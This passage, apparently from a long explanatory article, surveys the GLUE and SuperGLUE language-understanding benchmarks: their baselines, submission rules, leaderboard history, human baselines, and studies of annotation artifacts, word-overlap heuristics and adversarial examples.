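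For a pair of sentences, the attention mechanism then adds information from each sentence to the other. Let $u_1,\dots,u_M$ be the BiLSTM's vectors for the words of the first sentence and $v_1,\dots,v_N$ those for the second. For word $i$ of the first sentence, the model computes

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_j)}{\sum_{k}\exp(u_i\cdot v_k)},\qquad \tilde v_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is large when $u_i$ and $v_j$ have a large dot product, so $\tilde v_i$ summarizes the words in the second sentence that best match word $i$. A second BiLSTM processes the vectors $u_i$ and $\tilde v_i$ joined end to end. Taking the largest value of each coordinate across all the words gives one vector, $u'$, for the whole sentence. The same procedure with the two sentences swapped gives $v'$. A small classifier then receives $u'$ and $v'$, combined in the same way as in SentEval.

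In the joint version, all nine tasks share the BiLSTMs, but each has its own classifier. At each training step, the program picks a task at random, with probability proportional to the size of the task's training set. Based on the sizes in the dataset card, WNLI comes up about once every 1,500 steps.

Wang and colleagues tested seventeen baselines in the first version of the paper. Twelve were BiLSTMs, because they trained each of six designs both jointly across tasks and separately for each task. The other five used ready-made sentence vectors. The table shows four of the seventeen, with the two STS-B correlations averaged.

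| Baseline | GLUE score | CoLA | STS-B | QNLI | RTE | WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and ELMo, a separate network for each task | 64.8 | 35.0 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 50.4 | 65.1 |
| Attention and ELMo, trained jointly | 69.0 | 18.9 | 72.0 | 81.7 | 61.2 | 65.1 |
| GenSen, the best of the ready-made sentence vectors | 66.6 | 7.7 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 59.2 | 65.1 |
| Average of the word vectors | 58.9 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 75.1 | 54.1 | 62.3 |

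Joint training raised the GLUE score for four of the six designs and lowered it for two. It added 4.2 points to the design with attention and ELMo, despite a loss of 16 points on CoLA. Scores rose on STS-B and RTE, as the organisers had hoped for tasks with little training data. The network trained on RTE alone did no better than guessing on that task.

The gain on QNLI is harder to attribute to shared knowledge. QNLI has over 100,000 training examples of its own, yet the separate network scored 14 points below a classifier that just averages word vectors. The separate network probably trained badly. Wang and colleagues used the same settings for every task to keep the comparison with joint training fair, and they warned that their single-task results were generally not the best available. So part of the 4.2 points probably reflects weak single-task results. They concluded only that joint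 training did not immediately bring substantial improvements over separate models.

GenSen did surprisingly well for a model that compresses each sentence separately. Its creators had trained it on several tasks at once, including inference and predicting neighbouring sentences. It beat every BiLSTM on STS-B, and Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that a model needs training data from outside GLUE to solve that task. All five sets of ready-made vectors scored poorly on CoLA, between 0 and 7.7.

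No baseline beat the majority class on WNLI. Nine of the seventeen matched it with a score of 65.1, or 95 correct answers out of 146, and the other eight scored lower. Many later entrants submitted the majority answer for every example instead of trying to solve the task. Because the GLUE score is an average over nine tasks, this added 7.2 points to each of their scores.

Devlin and colleagues left WNLI out of the average in their BERT paper, so that average is not the official GLUE score. BERT's official score was 80.5 at the time. A model with that score and 65.1 on WNLI would average 82.4 on the other eight tasks, nearly two points higher.

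### The submission rules

According to the final GLUE paper, each user could make at most two submissions a day, a limit meant to avoid overfitting to the private test data. Wang and colleagues also published development-set results for their baselines, so other researchers could compare their own results without using a submission.

SuperGLUE, a year later, had a stricter limit of two submissions a day and six a month. The daily limit alone would allow about 60 a month, so the monthly cap cut the total by a factor of ten. The cap was probably new with SuperGLUE, because the GLUE paper gives only the daily limit and Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues list refined usage rules among the changes from GLUE. The organisers may have later applied the cap to GLUE's own website, but neither paper mentions this.

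Some of SuperGLUE's other rules look like lessons from GLUE:

- Entrants may not use the unlabelled test sentences in any way while developing a system.
- A system may not share information between separate test examples. This would rule out treating QNLI as a ranking problem.
- Entrants must use the copies of the datasets that SuperGLUE distributes, because other public copies sometimes have different splits, and an example from the test set could be in someone else's training set.

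The daily limit has spread to benchmarks in other languages. bgGLUE, a set of nine tasks in Bulgarian, also allows at most two submissions a day.

Neither the GLUE paper nor the SuperGLUE paper defines a "user", which could mean an account, a person or a whole research group. A group of ten people with an account each could make twenty submissions a day under either of the first two readings, but only two under the third. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025), a retrospective on a series of image-recognition contests on CodaLab, reports some evidence that competitors registered several accounts to get around the submission limit. The organisers couldn't prove it, so they took no action.

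GLUE's website was probably still scoring submissions in early 2026, or shortly before. Wizwand's *Natural Language Understanding on GLUE (Full Suite Reporting)*, a page that collects published results, has entries from February 2026 that give LLaMA and Mamba 65.1 each on WNLI, the majority-class score on the test set. It can't be a development-set score, because that set has 71 examples, and 46 right answers make 64.8% while 47 make 66.2%. Their QQP scores, 68.0 and 64.8, are also typical of F1 on the test set and far below what even the 2018 baselines got on the development set. Someone could have filled in the well-known 65.1 without submitting anything, but the QQP scores would be hard to obtain without the hidden labels.

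### Which test labels were private

GLUE distributes no test labels for any task. *EmbBERT* (2025), a paper on language models for devices with under two megabytes of memory, describes the official labels as public only for the training and development sets. But the organisers built GLUE from existing datasets, and in most cases the datasets' creators had already released the test labels.

Only four of the nine test sets had labels that were never public:

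- **CoLA, MNLI and QQP.** Wang and colleagues used the standard test sets and got the labels privately from the people who had made the datasets. For CoLA and MNLI this was easy, as Bowman had helped to create both. For QQP, the labels came from employees of Quora.
- **WNLI.** The test puzzles were new, so there was no older public copy of the answers.

In a short version of the paper for a November 2018 workshop, Wang and colleagues wrote that the test data was private to ensure that people used the benchmark fairly.

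For SST-2, MRPC, STS-B, QNLI and RTE, the protection depends mostly on entrants' honesty. An entrant could download the original dataset, match its sentences to GLUE's and read off the answers. QNLI would take more work, because the entrant would have to find each question in SQuAD, the original dataset, and check whether the sentence contains the marked answer. The submission limit doesn't restrict anyone who has the original labels, since they can score as many versions of a model as they like without submitting them. Entrants could also cheat unintentionally, because the web text used to pre-train a model may include a labelled copy of the dataset.

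Wang and colleagues described the leaderboard as based primarily on private test data. This is true of the number of examples, since the four private test sets contain 97% of them, nearly all from QQP, but not of the GLUE score, since the other five tasks make up five ninths of it. Replacing the 70.0 baseline's answers on those five tasks with the public labels would have raised its score to 83.0, above BERT's 80.5, without any change to the model.

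Perfect scores on five tasks would have exposed such a cheat immediately, but a few extra points on RTE would have been much harder to spot. The scores on the private tasks are therefore the safest evidence on the leaderboard. One of those tasks, WNLI, did not help distinguish between models in 2018, which left CoLA, MNLI and QQP, a third of the GLUE score.

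## From 70 to 91: the leaderboard race of 2018 to 2023

Between April 2018 and January 2022, the best score on GLUE's leaderboard rose from 70.0 to 91.3. The table lists the main steps. Some dates are those of a published copy of the leaderboard, so a model may have reached its score a little earlier.

| Date | Model | Developer | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | BiLSTM with attention and ELMo | GLUE's organisers | 70.0 |
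| June 2018 | GPT | OpenAI | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 80.5 |
| 24 May 2019 | MT-DNN | Microsoft | 83.9 |
| 6 June 2019 | MT-DNN with a new method for WNLI | Microsoft | 87.6 |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet | Carnegie Mellon University and Google | 88.4 |
| 25 July 2019 | RoBERTa | Facebook | 88.5 |
| September 2019 | ALBERT | Google | 89.4 |
| December 2019 | ERNIE | Baidu | just over 90 |
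| January 2021 | DeBERTa | Microsoft | 90.8 |
| End of 2021 | T-NLRv5 | Microsoft | 91.2 |
| 1 January 2022 | Vega v1 | JD.com | 91.3 |

### What each model changed

GPT replaced the LSTMs of the baselines with a transformer, a network that uses attention to relate the words of a text directly to one another. OpenAI pre-trained it to predict the next word, so it could use only the context to the left. BERT used the context on both sides and was also larger, and it scored almost eight points more. (The SuperGLUE paper by Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues gives BERT 80.2, slightly less than the 80.5 in Nangia and Bowman.)

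Microsoft built MT-DNN on top of BERT and fine-tuned it jointly on all the sentence-pair tasks. Half of its gain over BERT came from RTE.

XLNet predicted the words of a passage in random order, which let it learn from the context on both sides of a word without masking any. It also trained on nearly ten times as much text as BERT, so it was unclear which change had helped.

In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) tested this by keeping BERT's architecture and its task of predicting hidden words but changing the rest of the training. They used larger batches, hid different words each time a sentence came up, and dropped BERT's second task, which was to judge whether two passages belonged together. BERT's accuracy on the MNLI development set was 86.6%. The new recipe reached 89.0% when trained on roughly the same text, though the model read about three times as many sequences. Using ten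 times as much text raised accuracy to 89.3%, and training five times as long raised it further to 90.2%, slightly above XLNet's 89.8%.

BERT's design could match XLNet's results with enough data and training, and Liu and colleagues questioned how much architecture and pre-training objective mattered compared with those two factors. A higher place on the leaderboard could reflect a better idea or just a larger budget. The first fifth of RoBERTa's training steps alone took about a day on 1,024 graphics processors.

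*ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cut the number of parameters by having all the layers share one set and by shrinking the table of word vectors. With a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces and internal vectors of 4,096 numbers, BERT's design would need 30,000 × 4,096, or 123 million, parameters for that table. ALBERT stores 128 numbers per word piece and a matrix that expands them to 4,096, which takes 30,000 × 128 + 128 × 4,096, or 4.4 million. The largest ALBERT had 235 million parameters, against 334 million for the larger BERT. Training it didn't take less computation, though, because its layers were much wider, and it processed data about three times more slowly.

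ERNIE was the first model to score above 90, according to MIT Technology Review's *Baidu has a new trick for teaching AI the meaning of language*. Baidu pre-trained it on a series of tasks, adding new ones as training went on.

Progress then slowed to about a point in two years. DeBERTa represented a word's content and its position separately, and Microsoft enlarged it to 1.5 billion parameters. T-NLRv5 had up to 5.4 billion parameters and learned to find and correct words in a text that an auxiliary model had replaced. Microsoft's *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining for best language representation* describes T-NLRv5 as the first model to reach the human level on MNLI and RTE, the last two tasks where people were still ahead.

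Vega v1 was smaller, with 1.3 billion parameters. It learned to spot words that the training program had shuffled or replaced, and later also to give a sentence and its corrupted copy similar vectors. Zhong, Ding and colleagues write in *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (2023) that it was the first to beat people on both SST-2 and WNLI. Their table includes another entry that beat people on WNLI, by 96.6 to 95.9. Vega v1's lead over people on SST-2 was 97.9 to 97.8, too small to mean much.

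The rise was uneven across tasks. Vega v1 scored 21.2 points higher than the launch baseline, and 11.8 of those points came from CoLA, RTE and WNLI, where the early models had been weakest. SST-2 contributed only 0.8, because the baseline had already scored 90.4 on it.

The leader seems to have last changed in late 2022, when Microsoft announced that T-ULRv6, a multilingual model with 4.6 billion parameters, had taken first place. If Vega v1's entry was still on the leaderboard, T-ULRv6 must have scored at least 91.3. CodeSOTA's *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, a page that compiles published results, reports very few new submissions since then and none from the developers of the best-known large models, such as GPT-5 and Claude.

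Researchers still use GLUE to compare small models, mostly on the development sets. *NeoBERT* (2025), for example, cites the benchmark's wide use as a reason to report GLUE scores, despite its long-recognised limitations. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) reports 91.0 for a model with 380 million parameters, but this average leaves out WNLI and so isn't directly comparable with leaderboard scores. RoBERTa's development-set results average 88.9 over the same eight tasks, so the gain in seven years is about two points. Park and colleagues also found that their models' GLUE scores levelled off after one to two trillion words and word pieces of training, even though the models kept getting better at predicting hidden words.

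### Methods for gaining points on the leaderboard

The leading entries of July 2019 were ensembles. Liu and colleagues combined five to seven fine-tuned models per task, or 45 to 63 copies of a 355-million-parameter network across the nine tasks. The copies make partly different mistakes, so combining their predictions removes some of the errors. Few people would run so many copies in practice, but the leaderboard ranked entries only by score.

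Another method helped with small training sets. For RTE, STS-B and MRPC, Liu and colleagues started from a RoBERTa model already fine-tuned on MNLI instead of the pre-trained one. The model had therefore trained on MNLI's 393,000 inference examples before RTE's 2,490. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on RTE both ways and found that starting from MNLI raised its accuracy from 71.6% to 79.0%.

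Unlike these two methods, treating QNLI as a ranking task works only on the leaderboard, because it exploits how the organisers built the test. Suppose a model assigns one sentence a 70% chance of containing the answer to a question and another sentence 60%. It accepts both if it classifies each sentence separately, but only the first if it ranks them. Several teams used ranking for their leaderboard entries.

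Liu and colleagues write that ranking makes QNLI significantly easier and that the results are not directly comparable with BERT's. They used it for their leaderboard entry anyway, because other recent entries had. RoBERTa scored 98.9 on the test set with ranking and 94.7 on the development set without it. That difference adds half a point to the GLUE score, though some of it probably comes from the use of an ensemble for the test entry. XLNet and RoBERTa were only 0.1 points apart overall, so a team that did not use ranking would have fallen behind for reasons unrelated to its model.

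WNLI needed a more thorough change. Vid Kocijan and colleagues published the method that most teams adopted in May 2019, and Liu and colleagues used a version of it. Microsoft (2019) gives the example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Instead of judging one candidate for "they" at a time, RoBERTa learned to compare them:

1. The training program takes a sentence for which it knows the right candidate, here "the city councilmen".
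2. A parser extracts the other noun phrases, such as "the demonstrators", "a permit" and "violence", as wrong candidates.
3. The model gives each candidate a score, and training pushes the right one above the wrong ones.

Let $s(c)$ be the score of candidate $c$, let $c^+$ be the right candidate and $c^-$ a wrong one. In its basic form, the quantity that training reduces (a margin ranking loss) is

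$$\max\bigl(0,\; m - s(c^+) + s(c^-)\bigr)$$

The loss is zero once the right candidate leads by at least the margin $m$. One labelled sentence gives several comparisons to learn from. The method requires the right answer for each example, so Liu and colleagues could not use those labelled "not entailment", which make up more than half of the training set. RoBERTa still scored 89.0% on the WNLI test set.

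Vega v1's developers trained their model on the test sentences. The model guessed the labels of the WNLI test examples, and they fine-tuned it on the training set plus those guesses. They repeated this with each new model's guesses until the results settled. They used a similar procedure on CoLA, after adding sentences from elsewhere. The developers did not see the true labels, but a model tuned to 146 particular test examples may do less well on other pronoun puzzles. SuperGLUE's rules would not have allowed this procedure.

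### The human baseline

Nangia and Bowman measured human performance on GLUE in 2019, after BERT had raised the question of how much room for improvement was left. They hired crowdworkers, who first practised on 20 development examples of a task, with short written instructions and the option to reveal the right answers as they went. Anyone who got less than 65% right in practice could not continue.

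Nangia and Bowman then drew 500 test examples from each task, except WNLI, where they used 145. Five workers labelled each example, and the majority answer counted, though for STS-B the five ratings were averaged. The GLUE website can't score part of a test set, so the organisers scored these answers privately. The workers' GLUE score was 87.1.

The table below gives the results by task. Where a task has two metrics, the table shows their average. The last two columns cover only the examples on which all five workers agreed.

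| Task | People | BERT | Vega v1 | People, unanimous | BERT, same examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 73.8 | 83.6 | 69.2 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 97.9 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 87.4 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 90.8 |
| STS-B | 92.7 | 87.1 | 93.3 | 96.8 | 89.1 |
| QQP | 70.0 | 80.7 | 83.9 | 81.8 | 85.3 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 86.3 | 92.0 | 98.9 | 93.6 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 96.7 | 95.1 | 93.6 |
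| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 92.4 | 97.4 | 73.0 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 59.3 |
| GLUE score | 87.1 | 80.5 | 91.3 | 93.7 | 83.5 |

Nangia and Bowman called their estimate conservative because the workers were not experts and had only brief instructions and 20 examples to learn from. An earlier test on CoLA by Warstadt and colleagues supports this. The majority answer of five linguists scored 71.3, 4.9 points above the crowdworkers' score.

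The number of examples seen probably mattered most on MRPC and QQP, where BERT beat people. BERT had learned from 364,000 QQP examples what Quora counts as a duplicate. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned it on only 1,000 examples per task, it scored below people on both tasks, and its GLUE score dropped to 70.7.

On the QQP examples where all five workers agreed about whether two questions were duplicates, their answer matched the official label 89.4% of the time, so they unanimously contradicted the label on about one example in ten. BERT matched the label on 92.5% of the same examples. Some official labels may be wrong, and others may follow a convention that people can't guess from short instructions.

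But the unanimous score of 93.7 is not a better estimate of human performance, because selecting examples by human agreement removes the ones people find hard and so raises their score almost automatically. BERT is a useful comparison because its answers weren't used to select the examples. It gained 3.0 points on the unanimous examples while people gained 6.6, which fits the idea that unclear instructions had lowered the human score.

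### How WNLI decided the date

On 24 May 2019, the human score on GLUE was still 3.2 points higher than MT-DNN's. Two weeks later, Microsoft announced that MT-DNN had passed it with 87.6, mainly because of a new method for WNLI. The model's WNLI score had risen from 65.1 to 89.0. Since the overall score is an average over nine tasks, this accounted for 2.7 of the 3.7 points that the model gained.

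XLNet did slightly better on WNLI, with 90.4. Compared with the majority-class baseline, that added

$$\frac{90.4-65.1}{9}=2.8$$

points to its GLUE score. With majority-class answers, XLNet would have scored 88.4 − 2.8 = 85.6, which is below the human baseline. The 2.8 points came from 37 more correct answers, 132 instead of 95, on a test set of 146 examples.

Before June 2019, models were already about level with people on the eight GLUE tasks other than WNLI. People average 85.9 on those tasks, and the MT-DNN of May 2019 averaged 86.2. WNLI gave people a 3.4-point advantage in the overall average at that time, slightly more than their whole lead, so this one very small task kept models behind people overall until someone found a way to solve it.

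The models' later lead also came mostly from a few tasks. Vega v1 scored 4.2 points higher than people, and 2.7 of those points came from MRPC and QQP, where the workers had struggled to match the labels.

### SuperGLUE

GLUE's organisers had begun work on a successor before models passed the human baseline. They introduced SuperGLUE in May 2019 and wrote that GLUE was no longer suitable for measuring progress.

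SuperGLUE kept the leaderboard, hidden test labels, equally weighted average and diagnostic set. It also kept GLUE's two hardest tasks, RTE and the pronoun puzzles, but dropped the puzzles' inference format. The model now receives a sentence with a marked pronoun and noun and decides whether the pronoun refers to the noun.

The other six tasks came from a public call that brought in about 30 proposals. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues tested the suitable ones on BERT and on people, and dropped those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training. The new tasks include question answering, with passages up to the length of a news article. Seven of the eight training sets have fewer than 10,000 examples.

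In the table, "BERT++" is BERT with extra training on a related dataset for four of the tasks. For tasks with two metrics, the score is the average of the two.

| Task | What the model decides | Training examples | BERT++ | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | the answer to a yes/no question about a passage | 9,427 | 79.0 | 89.0 |
| CB | whether a text commits its author to a claim inside it | 250 | 87.6 | 97.4 |
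| COPA | which of two events is the cause or effect of a third | 400 | 73.8 | 100.0 |
| MultiRC | which answers to a question about a paragraph are true | 5,100 | 47.1 | 66.9 |
| ReCoRD | which name is missing from a statement about a news article | 101,000 | 71.7 | 91.5 |
| RTE | entailment or not | 2,500 | 79.0 | 93.6 |
| WiC | whether a word has the same sense in two texts | 6,000 | 69.5 | 80.0 |
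| WSC | whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 554 | 64.3 | 100.0 |
| Average | | | 71.5 | 89.8 |

This time the organisers measured the human baseline before opening the leaderboard. In GLUE, models were already close to the human level by the time it was measured. The 18-point gap overstates how far behind humans the models of 2019 were in general, because the organisers had chosen the tasks partly for being hard for BERT. A model with different weaknesses could close some of the gap without being much better overall.

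The SuperGLUE paper predicted in May 2019 that the gap between models and humans would be hard to close. By October, Google's T5 had scored 89.3 on SuperGLUE, according to CodeSOTA. T5 was a transformer with 11 billion parameters that wrote its answer to every task as text.

Closing the last half point to the human baseline on SuperGLUE took more than a year. Neowin's *Microsoft's AI model has outperformed humans in natural language understanding* reports that a Google system called T5 + Meena scored 90.2 on 5 January 2021 and an ensemble of DeBERTa models scored 90.3 the next day. A single DeBERTa model also passed the human baseline, with 89.9. Models took about 20 months to pass the human baseline on SuperGLUE, compared with 14 on GLUE.

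JD.com's next model, Vega v2, led SuperGLUE with 91.3 on 8 October 2022, according to the abstract of its paper on HyperAI, a site that lists AI papers and results. The same page lists T-NLRv5's accuracy as 97.3% on the pronoun puzzles, where BERT had scored below the majority-class baseline.

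## Whether a high score showed understanding

There was a serious argument that models with high GLUE scores understood English sentences better than earlier models did, and had not merely adapted to nine datasets. Microsoft made a stronger claim in January 2021, when a DeBERTa model passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE. It called the result "an important milestone toward general AI", though few researchers would have gone that far.

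The argument that a high score showed understanding starts with the variety of the tasks. Different people had built the datasets for different purposes, using film reviews, news, Wikipedia and linguistics papers, so a trick that worked on one dataset was unlikely to work on the rest. Entrants could not look up the answers for four of the test sets. Google had not designed BERT for any one of the tasks, yet BERT beat the launch baseline on all of them except WNLI. The gains also carried over to tasks outside GLUE. Nangia and Bowman point out that models built on BERT came extremely close to human performance on the second version of SQuAD, and that BERT outscored individual experts on SWAG, a test in which models choose how a described situation continues.

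Natural language inference, the format of four of the nine tasks, also seemed hard to do well without understanding language. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues cite the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg's view that solving it perfectly would take human-level understanding of language. They then showed how well a model could score when it saw only the hypothesis, and so could not judge whether the premise supported it.

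### Answering without the premise

In natural language inference, a model given only the hypothesis should do no better than the majority-class baseline. Two groups tested this in 2018. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier based on the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text. Poliak and colleagues used a BiLSTM. The table gives both models' accuracy without the premise.

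| Data | Majority class | fastText | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2015 corpus of Bowman and colleagues | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

The cues came from the workers who wrote the hypotheses. They had to write one sentence for each label, and they fell into habits. They often made a contradiction by adding a negative word such as "nobody" or "never", a neutral sentence by adding a reason or purpose, and an entailed sentence by replacing a specific word with a general one. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions for the 2015 corpus encouraged these habits. For a sentence about two dogs in a field, the instructions gave "animals outdoors" as an example of entailment and puppies running "to catch a stick" as a neutral example. In the corpus, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of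 entailment, and purpose clauses are typical of neutral hypotheses. Even the most predictive words were fairly rare, so the classifiers must have combined many cues.

To see how much this had helped real models, Gururangan and colleagues split the MNLI examples into "easy" ones, which fastText got right without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three inference networks scored 77.0% on the whole matched set, 87.6% on the easy examples and 64.1% on the hard ones. They concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. But the network had also learned more than these cues, since its score on the hard examples was well above fastText's, which is 0% by definition, and the roughly 33% expected from random guessing.

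The problem affected only some kinds of data. Poliak and colleagues tested ten inference datasets, and on six of them a model that saw only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label. It did no better than that on a set of pronoun sentences that had been converted in the same way as WNLI. The largest relative gains were on the two corpora, one of them MNLI, in which workers wrote a hypothesis for a given label.

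Later models still benefit from the cues in MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from the examples, which leaves many of them difficult or impossible for a person to label. They then measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived. If $s_{\text{clean}}$ is its score on the original examples, $s_{\text{pert}}$ its score on the damaged ones and $c$ the score from guessing, the share it keeps is

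$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{pert}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c}$$

Researchers compared MNLI with ANLI, a 2020 inference dataset whose writers had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models, which left fewer easy cues to the answer. The table shows five of the systems they tested. RoBERTa was fine-tuned on inference data, while the other four are general-purpose models that were given only instructions.

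| Model | MNLI accuracy | Share kept without nouns | ANLI accuracy | Share kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

RoBERTa's 72 means that it still labelled between 72% and 73% of the MNLI examples correctly without their nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no link between the share of its performance a model kept and its exposure to MNLI in pre-training, which might have let it remember the examples. They also built 368 new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid the known cues, and volunteers checked the labels. Without nouns, all eight general-purpose models in the study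 kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style examples than on the others. The advantage reversed when the researchers removed function words, which include cues like "not", and left the nouns and verbs in place.

(Having a language model write the examples doesn't get rid of the cues by itself. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers without the premise also do well on inference data that language models wrote.)

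Only Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering, and it was also the only one of these systems that kept about as much on ANLI as on MNLI. This is weak evidence that reasoning removes the dependence on cues, because it comes from one model tested on 400 examples per task.

### Rules based on word overlap

A model can also use both sentences without working out what they mean. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI relied on three rules, each of which accepts a hypothesis because its words come from the premise. They built a test set called HANS in which the rules give the right answer half of the time.

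| Rule: the premise entails... | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| any complete phrase or clause in it (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

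HANS has 30,000 examples, 1,000 from each of 30 sentence templates. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including the smaller BERT, which scored about 84% on the MNLI test set. On HANS, all four were nearly perfect when the right answer was "entailment". When it wasn't, they scored below 10% in most cases, though guessing would score 50%. BERT did somewhat better than the others overall, but it scored 0% on pairs where the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, labeling "The judge called the lawyer" as entailing "The lawyer called the judge".

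MNLI scores could hardly have shown whether a model relied on the lexical overlap rule. The training set has 2,158 examples that fit the rule and only 261 that break it. If examples that break it are equally rare in the test sets, they make up about 13 of the 19,643 test examples. A model that always followed the rule would then lose less than 0.1 points on MNLI and less than 0.01 on the GLUE score.

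HANS is harder for people than MNLI is. Crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%), so the three rules don't explain their mistakes.

The failures on HANS probably came more from the training data than from the design of the models. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new sentences from the HANS templates to the MNLI training set, BERT did very well on HANS and its MNLI accuracy barely changed (84.4%, up from 84.1%). Other research had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects, but training on MNLI seems to have done little to make it use that distinction. When the researchers left some templates out of the additional data, BERT handled some of the missing types and failed completely on others.

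Fine-tuned models of this kind still fail on HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary fine-tuning scores 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the examples where the three rules fail, and 52.4% overall. The best corrective training method it lists for BERT raised the overall score to 65.0%. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) found that its fine-tuned baselines answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS examples.

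Large general-purpose models do better. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on five inference datasets without fine-tuning them. The models mostly did poorly with no examples in the prompt, but a few examples raised their accuracy sharply. The best model didn't exceed 70% on ANLI, but the top scores on the other four datasets, including HANS, were substantially higher. The near-zero scores of 2019 therefore apply to models fine-tuned on MNLI, not to language models in general.

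### The diagnostic set and adversarial rewrites

On GLUE's diagnostic set, the best result in mid-2019 was an $R_3$ of 0.42, according to Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, compared with 0.80 for the human experts. These values are easier to read as accuracies. Suppose a model's answers contain the three labels in the same proportions as the official ones, 42%, 35% and 23%. Chance agreement is then $0.42^2+0.35^2+0.23^2=0.35$, and the formula reduces to

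$$R_3=\frac{a-0.35}{1-0.35}$$

An $R_3$ of 0.42 corresponds to an accuracy of about 62%, and 0.80 to about 87%. By then, the best models' overall GLUE score was above the human baseline.

Models scored near or below chance on sentences with "or" and on sentences in which a negation reverses the usual direction of inference. Wang and colleagues had found that their own baselines treated a deleted word, or a more general word, as a sign of entailment, which gives the wrong answer in negative sentences. For example, "I have no pet squirrels" does not entail "I have no pets". This error is close to the subsequence rule that HANS tests. The baselines did well on sentences about "all" members of a group, with an $R_3$ of up to 0.85, but the organisers thought that models could often get the answer from the word "all" alone.

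The 0.42 figure is from 2019 and doesn't describe current models. Later results on SuperGLUE's copy of the diagnostic set are not directly comparable, because that version merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label.

In *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), Wang, Xu and colleagues looked for models' weaknesses on five GLUE tasks by changing the examples until the models failed. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, draws on 14 methods. Some programs swap words for synonyms or insert typing errors, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish", while others rephrase the sentence or append an irrelevant link. The benchmark also includes examples that people had written to fool models.

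For the automatic changes, the researchers kept an example only if it fooled BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. At least four of five annotators then had to agree on a label that matched the original. The researchers rejected about 90% of the candidates. The paper's breakdown shows that most of these never reached the annotators, because they didn't fool all three models or altered too many words, although the abstract attributes the rejections to changed or confusing meanings. Of the candidates that reached the annotators, between half and 70% failed.

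| Model | Ordinary GLUE examples | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 |

These drops overstate how fragile the models were in ordinary use. BERT and RoBERTa were almost certain to score low, because the researchers had selected examples that fooled other copies of the same models. The results for T5, ALBERT, DeBERTa and ELECTRA are more informative, because those models weren't used to select the examples, and each still lost more than 30 points. This is good evidence that many small changes mislead models but not people, though it doesn't show how often such changes occur in real text.

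AdvGLUE includes 193 examples from ANLI, so results on ANLI give some idea of how later models would do on AdvGLUE. DeBERTa scored 22.8% on those examples. The best of the models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested in November 2026 scored 75% to 78% on ANLI's own test sets. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ, but the gap is much too large for that difference to explain.

### Labels that people dispute

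This section has so far treated the official labels as correct, which is doubtful for QQP. Nangia and Bowman had to write their instructions without the material that Quora had used to create the dataset, and a few of the 25 random pairs they print show why that was hard. Asking about preparing for a job interview counts as a duplicate of asking about preparing for one's first job interview. Asking how to know whether you are in love also counts as a duplicate of asking how to know whether you are in love or just attracted to someone. But asking which countries offer free education to Indian students does not count as a duplicate of asking which European countries offer them mostly free university education. In all three pairs, one question is narrower than the other, and it isn't obvious which kinds of narrowing matter to Quora.

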